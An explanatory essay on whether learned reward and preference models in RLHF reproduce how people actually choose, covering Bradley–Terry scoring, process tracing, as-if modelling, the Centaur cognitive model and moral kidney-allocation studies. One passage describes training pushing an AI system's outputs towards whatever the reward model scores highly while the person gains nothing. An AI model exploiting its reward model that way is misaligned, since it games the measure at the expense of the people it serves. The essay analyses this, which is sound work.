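# Testing whether learned models of human preference match how people decide

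## Reward models, and the records people leave while deciding

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. Developers fit the function to human preferences, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), exists because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. For example, most people can pick the better of two replies, although nobody has a formula for a helpful one.

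*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats as standard. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. Software fitted a scoring function to these judgments and trained the robot or game player on the scores while contractors continued to judge new pairs. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

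For language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The scorer is usually a language model too. Engineers commonly attach a small final layer that outputs a single score, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Besides using these scores in training, developers use them to select training data and to choose among candidate outputs, according to Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*.

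### From picks to scores

A preference model, meaning a formula that gives the probability that a person picks one option over another, connects the picks to the scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of options A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies to the same prompt score 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, the gap is 1.2, and the chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

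Fitting compares these forecasts with people's actual picks. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.77, about 0.26. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.23, about 1.5, which is more than five times as large. Training adjusts the scoring function to lower the total loss over all pairs, so a pick of B pushes B's score up and A's down. If 70% of people choose A when shown this pair, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, a gap that reflects only how often people picked A.

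Developers test a reward model on pairs of replies held out of training. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, which *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) defines as the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. The measure doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, so a model can be accurate and still badly overconfident.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.4% accuracy on labelers whose picks were used in training and 69.6% on labelers whose picks were not. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. A model could exceed that rate by always siding with the majority. If people split p to 1 − p on a pair of responses, two randomly chosen labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72.6% implies a best possible accuracy of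 about 84%.

Newer results vary considerably with the material. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. Accuracy ranged from 57% for a public model on coding to 88% for a proprietary one on mathematics. Zhou and Li tested 24 models on prompts that call for different styles of reply. The best reached 70% on pairs, but it ranked the right reply first out of four only 49% of the time. Language models wrote those prompts and replies, so the test measures sensitivity to a stated preference more than agreement with people's actual choices.

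### Noisy rationality

The same assumption extends to choices that do not look like picking from a pair. In its general form, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β = 0 means completely random choice, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. With the gap of 1.2 from the example, the chance of choosing the better option is 65% at β = 0.5, the same 77% as before at β = 1, and 97% at β = 3.

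The reward of a sequence of actions is the sum of the rewards at each step. Christiano and colleagues put these sums into the Bradley–Terry formula to compare two clips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the idea to demonstrations as well. They treat a person's demonstration of a task to a robot as a choice from all the sequences the person could have performed. The formula stays the same, but the list of options is much longer. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have left it alone.

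The formula may not describe human error well. Christiano and colleagues assumed an additional 10% chance of a random answer, because people still make slips when one clip is obviously better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats error as uniform noise when much of it is systematic. Their example is the Linda problem, in which most people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. With any positive β, the formula assumes people choose the better option at least half the time, so a reward model fitted to such answers will give the mistaken one the higher score.

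Jeon and colleagues also derive the exponential formula by assuming that an agent's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and otherwise assuming as little as possible. The premise is about how good the choices are, not how the agent arrives at them.

### Four ways to choose a flat

Psychologists have studied that missing part mostly with options that differ on several attributes, which are features that can affect a choice. Suppose someone is choosing between four flats, each scored from 1 to 9 on every attribute. A higher score is always better, so a 9 for rent means the rent is low. The person cares most about rent and least about quiet.

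| Flat | Rent (weight 4) | Commute (weight 3) | Size (weight 2) | Quiet (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 53 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 67 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 52 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Weighted adding multiplies each score by its weight, sums the results and picks the option with the highest total, flat B. Tallying counts the attributes on which each option is best, and picks flat C, which is best on two. The version of the threshold rule in *Measurements of Rationality* requires a minimum score on every attribute, and with a minimum of 4, only flat D qualifies. Lexicographic choice decides on the most important attribute that differs between the options. Here that attribute is rent, so the rule picks flat A, which has the best rent. Psychologists often call this rule "take-the-best".

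*A new task format for investigating information search and organization* (Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger, 2014) classifies weighted adding as compensatory, meaning that a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another. Flat B's commute, for example, makes up for its noise. Tallying is also compensatory, but it is a heuristic, a rule that ignores part of the information, because it discards the weights and the size of each difference. Under lexicographic choice, flat C's quiet cannot make up for its rent, however quiet it is.

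The four rules lead to four different flats, so a single pick from this table would help show which rule a person used. Researchers construct such tables deliberately. In one from *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, weighted adding, tallying and take-the-best each select a different washing machine. In the study's easiest table, all three select the same machine, so the pick doesn't show which rule the person used.

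### What a decision leaves behind

When people's choices are uninformative, researchers can use process data, which are records of how someone reached a decision. Collecting and analysing these records is called process tracing.

Mouselab hides the table's entries behind boxes. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) describes the original version, made for gambles, in which a person clicks on boxes to uncover payoffs and probabilities before choosing. In the web version, which *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* uses, a box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so the log records the order and duration of the look-ups. With the flats, a lexicographic chooser would open the four rent boxes and stop. Someone who applied thresholds flat by flat,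 dropping each flat at its first failing score, would open eleven boxes. Someone using weighted adding would need to open all sixteen.

So does tallying, though, and the log doesn't record the arithmetic that follows a look-up. The boxes can also change the behaviour under study. Opening them takes effort, which *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* gives as a reason to prefer eye tracking. Layout matters too. Ettlin and colleagues note that people search more attribute by attribute when the attributes run along rows, in the direction of reading.

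Eye tracking records where a person looks, and for how long, while the whole table stays in view. *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* points out that it needs more equipment, expertise and time than mouse tracking. A person who looks at the rent column for a long time may be weighing the rent, comparing it, or may have just forgotten it.

Response times take almost no effort to collect. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, though their loss function uses only the verdicts. Response times are ambiguous, because a fast answer can come from someone who barely looked or from someone who has practised an efficient method. Learning more from them requires a theory of how people reach a decision over time, such as the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary.

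In think-aloud studies, people speak their thoughts while they work. The recording can contain reasons and intermediate steps that clicks and eye movements would not show, but it misses whatever people don't say, and talking may disturb their thinking. *Paving the Way to Eureka* cites one study in which speaking interfered with solving insight problems and another that found no effect on generating ideas.

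People usually write down their reasons after choosing, and they may not know how they chose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know this in five studies. Participants made choices and then reported how they had made them, and the researchers compared each report with the process that computational modelling inferred from the choices. Accuracy varied substantially between people but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Because the researchers inferred the process and did not observe it directly, a match shows only that a person's report fits their choices.

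### Three claims a preference model can make

The weakest claim for a preference model is that it predicts people's choices. A model meant to do only this is called an as-if model, because people choose as if they carried out its calculations, whether or not they do. A stronger claim is that the model's trade-offs match the person's, so that the same gain in one attribute makes up for a given loss in another. The strongest claim is process fidelity, which means that the model follows the same steps as the person.

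A model can predict people's choices well and still get their trade-offs wrong. If the cheaper flat in every pair is also the quieter one, a person who cares only about rent and a person who cares only about quiet will choose the same flats. A model could put all the weight on the wrong attribute and lose no accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

Correct trade-offs also don't guarantee that a model follows the right steps. If the weights in the flat example were 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and scores were whole numbers from 1 to 9, a one-point lead on rent would outweigh the largest possible deficit on everything else, which is 888. Weighted adding would then pick the same flat as lexicographic choice in every possible table. Over that range the two are outcome-equivalent models, which predict the same choices but reach them differently. If commute scores could run up to 20, the models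 would sometimes predict different choices.

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) give a less contrived case in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*. They simulated people choosing between job candidates by consulting one attribute per decision, drawn at random with probability equal to its weight. Although these simulated people never combine attributes, a regression on their choices recovers nearly the same weights as it does for simulated people who average all the attributes.

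Response times can help distinguish take-the-best, in which a person decides on a single attribute, from weighted averaging. Someone using take-the-best should answer faster when the candidates differ sharply on individual attributes, even if their weighted averages are equally close, while someone who averages should not. In an experiment with 54 participants, Atun and colleagues found no such speed-up among those whose choices and accuracy fitted both accounts, which favours averaging for those people. For about a third of the participants, the choices alone already fitted take-the-best better.

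A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is evidence that it predicts choices, but only for pairs like the ones in its training data. Training an AI system with the reward model pushes the system's outputs towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of output that no labeler ever compared. Developers could also test the reward model's trade-offs and steps against what people look up, how long they take and what reasons they give. Whether they should depends partly on whether matching how people decide improves predictions outside the range of cases used to fit the model. It also depends on what the model is for. Horter and colleagues want to recover what people would prefer without their biases, and a model that copied every step of human deciding would copy the biases too.

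## The view that predicting choices is enough

Long before anyone fitted a reward model, economists defended models based on calculations that nobody does in their head. In the 1940s, surveys found that business managers did not set prices or hire workers using the calculations in economics textbooks, and some economists took this as evidence against the textbooks. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, answered that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions hold, because no theory's assumptions are fully realistic.

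Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. A physicist could predict the player's shots by assuming that the player measures every angle and solves the equations of motion. The player does neither, but wouldn't be an expert without reaching roughly the same results. Friedman similarly claimed that firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to go out of business, whatever their managers think they are doing. He compared testing a theory by questioning managers to asking octogenarians why they had lived so long, though he accepted that the managers' answers might suggest leads.

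The claim that predictions are the proper test applies to any model. Friedman's reason for expecting an as-if model to pass that test applies to fewer cases, because it depends on a process that weeds out people who do badly. No such process removes labelers who prefer the longer of two replies for no good reason, so a developer can't assume that a formula for near-optimal choice will predict labelers' choices.

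Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, go further than Friedman. They hold that economic theory isn't about mental steps, so evidence about those steps can't count against it. For them, "people maximise utility" means only that people's choices are consistent enough for a numerical scale to summarise. Eye tracking that showed a flat-hunter never glanced at the noise ratings would not count against the theory, but the same person choosing flat A over B, B over C and C over A would. A commentator at Econlib (2006) accepts that evidence about mental steps can't refute such a theory, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer treat the separation of the two fields almost as a matter of definition.

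The behavioural economist Colin Camerer rejected that definition. If economics studies whatever influences economic choices, then it includes what people notice as much as it includes prices. He drew a comparison with the theory of the firm, in which economists once treated a firm as a box that turned labour and capital into goods, and learned more about firms' behaviour by modelling the contracts and incentives inside. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that conventional economics already uses evidence other than choices, because the theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

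Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, extend the complaint about unrealistic models to behavioural economists, who advertise their psychological realism. Prospect theory, the best-known behavioural model of risky choice, uses extra parameters to adjust a gamble's payoffs and probabilities before multiplying and adding them. Anyone who doubts that people think through the textbook calculation should doubt this one more, because it has more steps. Berg and Gigerenzer object that researchers add such parameters to fit choices better instead of specifying a process they have evidence for. This is a serious objection to presenting the model as psychology, but someone who wants only predictions can accept it and still use the model, as long as the extra parameters also help predict choices that weren't used to fit it.

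### Why crude linear models do so well

Psychologists who studied expert judgment reached a similar position. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman fitted weighted sums of test scores to the verdicts clinicians had reached after seeing the same scores. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. A paramorphic model matches a judge's verdicts without establishing how the judge thinks.

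Robyn Dawes then showed that a linear model can predict well even when its weights are chosen crudely. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are not the ones that best fit the outcome. In one of its data sets, judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Regression weights reached 0.57 on students whose data had not been used to fit them, equal weights reached 0.60, and random weights with only their signs fixed reached 0.51. A linear model fitted to a judge's own predictions reached 0.50, well above the judge's own accuracy, because it applied the judge's weights consistently.

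Dawes was predicting grades, not verdicts, but the reason for the result applies to both. Take the flats again. Suppose one person cares only about rent, and a model gives rent, commute, size and quiet equal weight. Suppose also that scores on the four attributes are normally distributed with the same spread, and that every two attributes have the same correlation ρ. The correlation between the person's score for a flat and the model's is then

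r = √((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

and the two prefer the same flat in a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The table gives that probability, along with the figure for someone who uses the original weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Correlation between attributes | Equal weights agree with rent only | Equal weights agree with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 60% | 79% |
| 0 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 94% |
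| 0.8 | 87% | 97% |

When good rent tends to come with a good commute, a model based on commute also indirectly captures the effect of rent. Even with no correlation, a model with equal weights predicts the same choice as one with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on 87% of pairs. Real choices are also noisy, and when people disagree as often as InstructGPT's labelers did, a developer would need a lot of data to notice that a model's weights were somewhat wrong.

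Linear models can approximate many other decision rules, as long as a better score on an attribute never makes an option less attractive. They do worse when the best value lies in the middle, as with room temperature, or when one attribute reverses the effect of another. Because a linear model can predict choices well even with the wrong weights, its accuracy is poor evidence about the weights people use.

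### From gambles to Centaur

With enough data, a flexible model can both imitate people's choices and reveal patterns that theories have missed. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on people's choices between pairs of gambles. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the data covered about 13,000 problems and that a network captured regularities missed by all 21 existing theories.

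Peterson and colleagues compared neural networks under progressively looser constraints. One could learn only how much a payoff is worth to people, and it recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory. Another could assign any value to a gamble, as long as that value didn't depend on the alternative. The least constrained network took both gambles as input together, and it predicted best once it had enough data. This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternative. Using only choice data, the researchers found that people's choices between gambles violate that assumption.

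Process theories can also fail to fit choice data. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of standard learning models with neural networks and fitted the resulting models to a large set of human choices. The successful versions needed flexible memories of past rewards, which counts against a popular class of models in which people keep only a running estimate for each option.

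Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the approach to much more than gambles. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The collection, Psych-101, holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw, and each response with any feedback. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of the participants' responses.

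Centaur's average loss on participants held out of training was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Centaur assigned people's actual responses a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. When the researchers replaced the familiar story of spaceships seeking treasure with one about magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). On a gambling task with three options, its loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model. Its training had included versions with two options and with more than three, but none with three. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training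 set, Centaur's loss was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama.

Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers wrote three rules for choosing as weighted sums of the ratings. Weighted adding used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and tallying gave every expert a weight of 1. Take-the-best used 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so each expert outweighed all the less reliable ones combined. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed a fourth rule, which counts the good ratings and lets the most reliable expert break ties.

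The fourth rule fitted better than the other three, with an AIC of 181.7. (AIC measures misfit plus a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better.) Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against a majority. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best, which scored 71.7. From this they concluded that people combine heuristics and do not use weighted adding.

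That conclusion is hard to draw from choices, because averaging the scores from two weighted sums gives another weighted sum. An equal mixture of tallying and take-the-best has weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and a person who weighed all four experts that way would make exactly the same choices. The comparison is therefore evidence only against weighted adding with the four weights the researchers had fixed beforehand.

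### Whether Centaur follows the task

A formula can predict someone's next choice without using any information about the task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which one of two options pays better until the payoffs swap. If a participant changes options 5 times in 100 trials, predicting "same as last time" is right on 94 of the 99 trials after the first. But a formula that mostly repeats its last choice will tend to stay with the worse option after the swap when it plays the game itself.

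Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of Centaur's advantage to this kind of dependence between successive choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with altered transcripts. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted only the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J, and on two when they deleted everything except the choices. But its predictions got worse with every alteration.

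Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. The choices-only result is good evidence that it uses a shortcut on two tasks, but the fact that it ignored the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence. The altered transcripts still contained the participants' earlier responses, many of which were not J, so a person predicting a participant's next response should ignore the instruction too.

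Oh and Gobet distinguished these possibilities more carefully by training fourteen smaller models on the same data as Centaur. They kept the wording and the past choices but replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left predictions worse than chance. Models that relied on past choices alone would have kept their accuracy. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models had never seen such masked text in training. A second test avoided that problem by shuffling the trials instead. Shuffling made no difference in a task where trials were independent, but it did in one where earlier responses determined the order. The experiments suggest that Centaur-style models use both the task and the habits in people's choices, in proportions that vary with the task.

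It is less clear whether Centaur can produce human-like behaviour by itself. Binz and colleagues had it play a two-option gambling game using its own earlier choices. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues ran the same kind of game and found that Centaur did not respond as people do to having more turns left. In their game with swapped payoffs, some runs of Centaur never changed options, although they compared those runs with a simulated learner, not with people. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test outside its training data.

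Other critics object to calling Centaur a theory. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Someone who wants only predictions can accept that description. The objections by Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, are harder for that person to dismiss because they also concern failures to predict what people do. They report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

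Centaur's makers have responded mostly with new results. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report that on new tasks Centaur's fit to people improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. That supports some generalisation, but it doesn't show whether Centaur's predictions rely on the task or on habits.

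*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) introduces CORE, a model built from a few established ideas about memory, such as storing only what was surprising. Binz and Schulz were also first and last author on the Centaur paper. CORE has about 450,000 parameters, roughly 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. It predicted held-out choices better in 47 of 62 studies, with an average loss of 0.44 against Centaur's 0.65. Part of that gap may come from training data, because CORE was trained on other participants from the same studies, while Centaur's published training set was the older and smaller Psych-101.

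Binz and Schulz also call good prediction necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. When they had CORE simulate participants, 50 of 67 known effects appeared. One of the missing effects was the finding from consumer research that adding an inferior third product shifts people's preference from the cheaper option to the better one. A model can therefore predict choices accurately overall and still fail to reproduce how people trade price against quality.

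### What developers can afford to collect

Part of the practical argument for judging by choices is that they are easier to collect than other data. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only a few seconds per pair, and a chat product can record its users' picks without special equipment. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost every developer reduces feedback to a chosen and a rejected reply. Written critiques and marks on particular words carry more information, but they are harder to collect and developers seldom use them. Lambert puts a typical contract for plain preference data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. A developer who also paid for eye tracking would get fewer picks for the same money.

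Process data would also bring their own errors. Interpreting a response time or a long look takes a theory, and a wrong theory would introduce errors into the reward model. Interpreting a choice takes a simpler theory, that people usually choose what they prefer. This theory is sometimes wrong, as the Linda problem showed, but developers have only one theory to check.

Predicting what someone will choose is often enough. Software that ranks draft replies succeeds if it puts the one its user would pick at the top, whatever the user's reasons. Namazova and colleagues criticise Centaur on other grounds, but they would accept an opaque simulator of human participants if its behaviour were realistic. They point out that AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how proteins fold.

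In *What factors are most important in finding the best model of a psychological process?*, Evans (2020) defends quantitative fit even for models that claim to describe a process. Evans argues that researchers should use all the data they have, and that a correct prediction about a new situation is no better evidence for a model than a correct prediction about a familiar one. This is reasonable advice for choosing between theories once the data are in. A developer has a different problem, because the data don't yet include the replies that an AI system will produce after training. For a related reason, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers train the reward model to classify preferences, but their goal is a better AI system.

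### What has to hold for new cases

Friedman held that a hypothesis includes a statement of where it works, a condition that people who cite his essay often leave out. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Reward models seldom come with such a statement, and measuring held-out accuracy can't provide one.

An equal-weights model can be useful for the person who cares only about rent, as long as flats stay the way they were. If the attributes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the model's favourite out of 1,000 flats would have a rent score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 for the best available. That is a decent result given that the model's weights are wrong. But suppose a builder designs new flats to score highly on the model, and finds size and quiet cheaper to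 improve than rent. In the new flats, better size and quiet no longer go with better rent, so the model's scores rise while the person gains nothing.

The view that predicting choices is enough is more plausible when a preference model is used to choose among ordinary candidate replies than when an AI system is trained on the model's scores, because training can produce outputs unlike those people compared. For training, the view depends on assuming either that attributes will occur together in new outputs as they did in the old ones, or that every model that fits the old choices would rank the new outputs in nearly the same way. Joey Hong and colleagues have proved that, under certain conditions, small errors in a model of human choice lead to only small errors in the reward inferred from it.

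Oh and Gobet found that models with similar losses on familiar experiments can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. Eight of their models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments from outside the training set. After fine-tuning on human choices, all fourteen of their models beat the best untuned one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the unfamiliar ones.

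Someone who trusts only choices can answer this objection by continuing to collect them during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. New choices can correct a reward model where the outputs it scores highest have changed, even if nobody knows how the contractors decide. This works only if people can still tell which of the new outputs is better, and if developers ask them about the outputs that the reward model has scored wrongly.

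## The view that a model should decide the way people do

Asking people about new outputs is one way to catch a preference model's mistakes. Another approach is to build the model from the rules people use, in the hope that it will keep agreeing with them in unfamiliar cases. Supporters of this approach also think that, whether or not it improves prediction, a system that decides on someone's behalf should do so on grounds the person would recognise.

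Their most developed example is the allocation of donor kidneys. Roughly 100,000 people in the US need a transplant, and there are too few donors, so somebody has to decide who gets each kidney. Several research groups have proposed fitting models to people's moral judgments about such choices and using the models to guide policy or software. Many of these models use weighted adding.

### What people say about choosing a patient

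Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would decide which patient receives a transplant. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and first said which facts about a patient should count. They then chose between two patients three times and explained their reasons. Six attributes described each patient: expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

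In the first pair, the patients differed only on two attributes that the participant had called relevant, and each attribute favoured a different patient. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs. The researchers chose those pairs because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when shown them again. In the interviews, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A in the second pair and 12 in the third.

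Ten participants described using an attribute in ways that were not proportional to its value, such as applying a threshold. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum of the raw figures can't represent either rule, because it gives the second dependent as much weight as the first, and the sixth year as much as the second.

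Before deciding, seven participants also set aside differences they considered small. One of them ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year difference in life gained. When the remaining attributes favoured different patients, eight participants decided by one prominent attribute, and four gave each patient points. In the third pair, two people who each relied on a single attribute picked different patients, because one went by years of life gained and the other by time on the waiting list.

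How much some attributes mattered depended on other attributes. Two participants said that child dependents should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways.

Four of the 20 interviewees also changed their minds during the interviews about whether an attribute should count. One first ruled out working hours, then found them relevant as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. A model fitted to early answers could preserve opinions that people later dropped.

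Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, but their interviews also contain some evidence for such models. After participants had made three choices, the researchers showed them five descriptions of ways to decide. Most participants said their own method was closest to giving each attribute a priority weight and then adding or comparing the weights. They could say which weights were larger but couldn't put numbers on them, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Three choices per person are also too few to check whether people follow the rules they describe. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how varied people's explanations are than of how people decide.

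Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Others worried about errors, bias or a lack of empathy. Three participants hoped an AI would reason differently from them. They suspected their own judgments were biased, for instance because being a parent made them favour patients with children, and they imagined that an AI would be more objective.

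### Editing each attribute, then adding

Several of the same researchers later built a preference model that allows for such rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) divides a choice between two patients into two stages. First, an editing rule converts each attribute's value into a number. It might multiply the value by a weight, ignore it, flatten it beyond a threshold, or take its logarithm so that each extra year counts for less. Then an aggregation rule combines both patients' edited values into a choice.

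Suppose patient A has two dependents and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B has no dependents and would gain 40. If each dependent and each decade is worth one point, A gets 3 points and B gets 4. The chance of choosing B is 73% if the aggregation rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Now suppose the editing rule for life gained is the base-2 logarithm of the number of decades, so that 10, 20 and 40 years are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. Both patients then get 2 points, and the chance of choosing B falls to 50%.

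The editing rule for one attribute can also depend on other attributes of the same patient, which Cousins and colleagues call the context, written ω. For example, if the context is the number of dependents, the model can use one rule for the life gained by patients with dependents and another for those without.

### What follows from the axioms

The researchers also derive this form from axioms, which are conditions on H(x, y), the probability that a person chooses option x over option y.

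| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | The order of presentation makes no difference | H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x) |
| Weak transitivity | The probabilities for x against y and for y against z fix the probability for x against z | H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)), with f continuous |
| Codomain span | Every option has rivals that produce every possible probability | For each x and each p between 0 and 1, some y gives H(x, y) = p |
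| Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of changing two attributes separately fix the effect of changing both | If y′ and y″ each change one attribute of x, and y‴ makes both changes, H(x, y′) and H(x, y″) determine H(x, y‴) |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, but only for attributes outside the context | As above, with neither changed attribute in ω |

Theorem 3.4 in the paper states what each group of axioms implies. Its first result assumes only complementarity and a set of options that can be listed one by one. H can then be written as g(s(x) − s(y)), where s gives each option a score and g turns the difference in scores into a probability.

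This result rules out almost nothing about how people choose. The proof gives every option a different power of 2 as its score, so each difference in scores identifies one pair, and g can be defined to return the outcome for that pair. For example, if rock scores 1, paper 2 and scissors 4, a difference of 1 means paper against rock, so g returns a win for paper. A difference of 2 means scissors against paper, a win for scissors, and a difference of 3 means scissors against rock, a loss for scissors. The formula reproduces the game perfectly even though no option is best. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the result provides little structure.

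Weak transitivity and codomain span add the missing structure. With them, g must be a symmetric S-shaped curve σ that rises continuously from 0 to 1, and

H(x, z) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z)))

Here σ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a gap between scores, and under the formula, these gaps add up. With the logistic curve, a probability of 77% corresponds to a gap of 1.2. If a person chooses x over y 77% of the time and y over z 77% of the time, the gap between x and z is 2.4, so the person chooses x over z 92% of the time.

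Noninteractive compositionality then splits the score into one term for each attribute:

H(x, y) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)])

Each hᵢ is the editing rule for attribute i, and the aggregation rule adds their outputs and applies σ to the sum. If a patient with one improvement would be chosen over the original patient 77% of the time, and a patient with another improvement 70% of the time, a patient with both would be chosen 89% of the time. The conditional axiom gives the same formula, except that each hᵢ may change with the context.

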